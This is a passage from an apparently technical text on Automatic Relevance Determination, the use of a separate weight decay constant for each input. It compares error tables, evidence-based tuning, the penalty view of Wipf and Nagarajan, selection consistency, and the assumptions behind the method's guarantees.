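| One is 5, nine are 0 | 10 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| All ten are 2 | 10 | 8.7 | 14.5 |

Separate weight decay constants halve the error in the first problem. In the second, they do much worse than no weight decay, because there are no differences between the weights to detect.

In a network, however, all the weights from each input share one ARD constant. The table below repeats the calculation for ten inputs with eight weights each.

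| True weights | No decay | One shared constant | A constant per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input's weights are 2, the rest 0 | 80 | 24.3 | 12.8 |
| All weights are 2 | 80 | 64.7 | 71.2 |

Using a separate decay constant for each input still halves the error when most inputs are useless. When all the inputs matter equally, it does 10 per cent worse than a shared constant but better than no decay. ARD is therefore less risky in a network with several hidden units than in a linear model with one weight per input. This is only a rough guide, since in practice the data do not give independent measurements of the weights from an input to different hidden units.

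### The constant that ARD is trying to find

Aravkin and colleagues explain why tuning by the evidence tends to reduce squared error even if the prior is wrong. For a group of $m$ weights with prior variance $v=1/\alpha$, the expected squared error in the idealised case is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^2+m\,v^2}{(1+v)^2}$$

This is smallest when $v$ equals the average squared true weight, $\sum_i w_i^2/m$. The evidence method estimates $v$ by $\sum_i d_i^2/m-1$, and the mean of that estimate equals the ideal value. Replacing negative estimates with zero adds a small upward bias, which disappears as data accumulate if the true weights are not all zero.

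The losses in the ten-weight examples come from the uncertainty of this estimate. If all ten weights are 2, the ideal variance is 4 and gives a total error of 8.0, whether or not the weights share it. Estimating each variance from one measurement gives a standard deviation of 4.2 and raises the total error to 14.5. Estimating a shared variance from all ten gives a standard deviation of 1.3 and raises the error only to 8.7. Separate constants can help far more in the problem with one large weight, where ideal values would give an error of 1.0, against 7.1 for an ideal shared constant. Tuning loses about half of that advantage.

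The exact formulas do not apply when inputs are correlated, but Aravkin and colleagues proved a large-sample version for linear models with a fixed number of inputs. Each estimated prior variance still converges to the average squared true weight in its group. In the limit, this value minimises a squared error that weights each direction by the fourth power of its singular value, which measures how strongly the data respond to that direction. Well-measured directions therefore count much more than the others. Minimising prediction error would require second powers, so maximising the evidence is not exactly the same as optimising predictions. Aravkin and colleagues argue that the heavier weighting makes the estimate more stable, because poorly measured directions disturb it less.

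### The shape of the objective

None of these results helps if training stops at a poor local optimum. Wipf and Nagarajan (2007), in *A New View of Automatic Relevance Determination*, studied this problem for linear models with one constant per weight. They showed that ARD's final weights also minimise an ordinary penalised error,

$$\lVert\mathbf y-\Phi\mathbf w\rVert^2+\text{penalty}(\mathbf w)$$

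where $\Phi$ is the table of input values. The penalty has an unusual form. It depends on $\Phi$ and on the noise level, and in general it is not a sum of separate terms for each weight. Wipf and Nagarajan concluded that the old distinction between maximising over the constants and maximising over the weights is "somewhat tenuous". But the penalty is not the one that comes from averaging over $\alpha$ first, as Wolpert proposed, and nobody could write it down as a prior before seeing the inputs.

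If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the penalty separates into one term per weight, and the objective's only local optimum is the best solution. For a measurement $d$ above 1, the estimate is then $d-1/d$, known in statistics as the non-negative garrote. The lasso, which penalises absolute weights, subtracts a fixed amount from every measurement. If both methods remove measurements below 1, ARD reduces a measurement of 5 to 4.8, and the lasso reduces it to 4.0. *Bayesian Masking* (2015) derives the exact estimates for one weight and finds that ARD balances removing inputs and preserving large weights better than the lasso does.

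With more inputs than data points, the number of local optima can be very large. Wipf and Nagarajan considered the limit of no noise, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. In that limit, ARD's global optimum is the solution with the fewest nonzero weights, provided that solution is unique. Any penalty that treats the weights separately and always has this same global optimum has at least as many local optima as ARD, and usually far more. With 20 inputs and 10 data points, such a penalty has between 92,379 and 184,756 local optima.

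The usual training updates can still fail to reach even a local optimum. Under MacKay's update, a prior variance of exactly zero stays at zero even if another value would give higher evidence, and the update may also lower the evidence. Wipf and Nagarajan proposed a replacement that starts from the lasso solution and solves a series of lasso problems, recalculating the penalties after each one. They proved that it always converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the evidence can still rise in some direction. This guarantee covers only the optimization of the evidence. The sparsest solution to a noiseless problem need not give the best predictions from noisy data.

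### Whether ARD finds the right inputs

A method is selection-consistent if, as data accumulate, the probability that it keeps exactly the relevant inputs approaches one. Plain ARD is not selection-consistent even in the idealised linear case, because more data do not make it less likely to keep an irrelevant input.

Aravkin and colleagues show that the exponential hyperprior on the prior variance fixes this if its strength grows faster than the number of data points. The threshold for keeping an input then rises without limit, but it must rise more slowly than the number of data points, or relevant inputs would be removed too.

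For example, suppose one weight has its own weight decay constant, and the method keeps that weight only if its measurement $d$ satisfies $d^2 > \ln N$. For a relevant weight of 0.3, with unit noise in each data point, $d$ averages $0.3\sqrt N$.

| Data points | Irrelevant weight kept, plain ARD | Irrelevant weight kept, rising threshold | Relevant weight lost, rising threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
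| 100 | 32% | 3.2% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 0.2% | almost never |

At 100 data points, the stricter rule misses one relevant weight in five, whereas plain ARD would miss about one in forty. Consistency describes what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, so we cannot use it to choose between the rules on a small data set.

Aravkin and colleagues ran 300 simulations with uncorrelated inputs and 300 with correlated ones. Each simulation generated 100 data points from ten groups of four weights, at least half of which were irrelevant groups. Two versions of their method, which added inputs one at a time and used validation data to set the hyperprior, removed about 99 per cent of the irrelevant groups. A third version, which then tuned all the constants freely, removed about 76 per cent. The group lasso, which penalises the length of each group of weights, removed at most 40 per cent.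 These results support combining ARD with an explicit selection step more strongly than they support using the tuned constants alone to identify relevant inputs.

The theory is less complete for Gaussian processes. According to Cai, researchers have recently proved selection consistency with many inputs for hierarchical priors, which place further distributions on the lengthscales. The question remains open for plain ARD, which chooses the lengthscales that maximise the evidence. If new data points only fill in the same region more densely, even unlimited data may not determine the lengthscales. The linear proofs also do not carry over to neural networks, because the same input can act through different hidden units and the objective has many separate optima.

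### What the guarantees assume

The squared-error results hold even if the prior is wrong, provided that the model assumes the right noise level and the relationship is linear. Suppose the noise in the measured weights has a standard deviation of 2 and the model assumes 1. ARD then keeps a weight that is truly zero 62 per cent of the time instead of 32, and 71 per cent of the squared error caused by noise remains instead of a third. PAC-Bayes bounds remain valid for a poor model, but its low evidence makes them too weak to be useful.

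MacKay's theorem about fixing $\alpha$ guarantees that the predictions stay close to those of full Bayesian averaging under the same model, but both can be wrong if the model is bad. To check a linear model, MacKay suggests dividing the squared measurement in each independent direction by its variance under the model, which is $1+\lambda_a/\alpha$ with unit noise. The ratios should look like squares of standard Gaussian numbers. For the four widgets they are 1.13, 1.13, 0.87 and 0.87, which gives no reason for concern. A ratio of 25 would mean that a measurement was five standard deviations from its expected value under the model.

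The sequential identity and the PAC-Bayes bound also refer to the exact evidence, which nobody can compute for a large network. An error in approximating the evidence changes any bound calculated from it, even if the error hardly affects the choice of $\alpha$. Using a proven lower limit on the evidence keeps the PAC-Bayes bound valid but makes it looser.

Finally, the guarantees require new cases to come from the same distribution as the training data, which those in the winter test period of the energy competition did not. ARD is especially vulnerable when an input that varied little in training varies more later. Suppose an input has a true weight of 1 in a linear model with unit noise, but its standard deviation over 100 training cases is only 0.1. The error in estimating its weight is then typically about as large as the weight itself, and ARD removes the input 48 per cent of the time.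 Removal adds only 0.01 to the average squared error on new cases if the input still varies as little. If its standard deviation rises to 1, removal adds 1.0, which doubles the error that the noise alone would cause.
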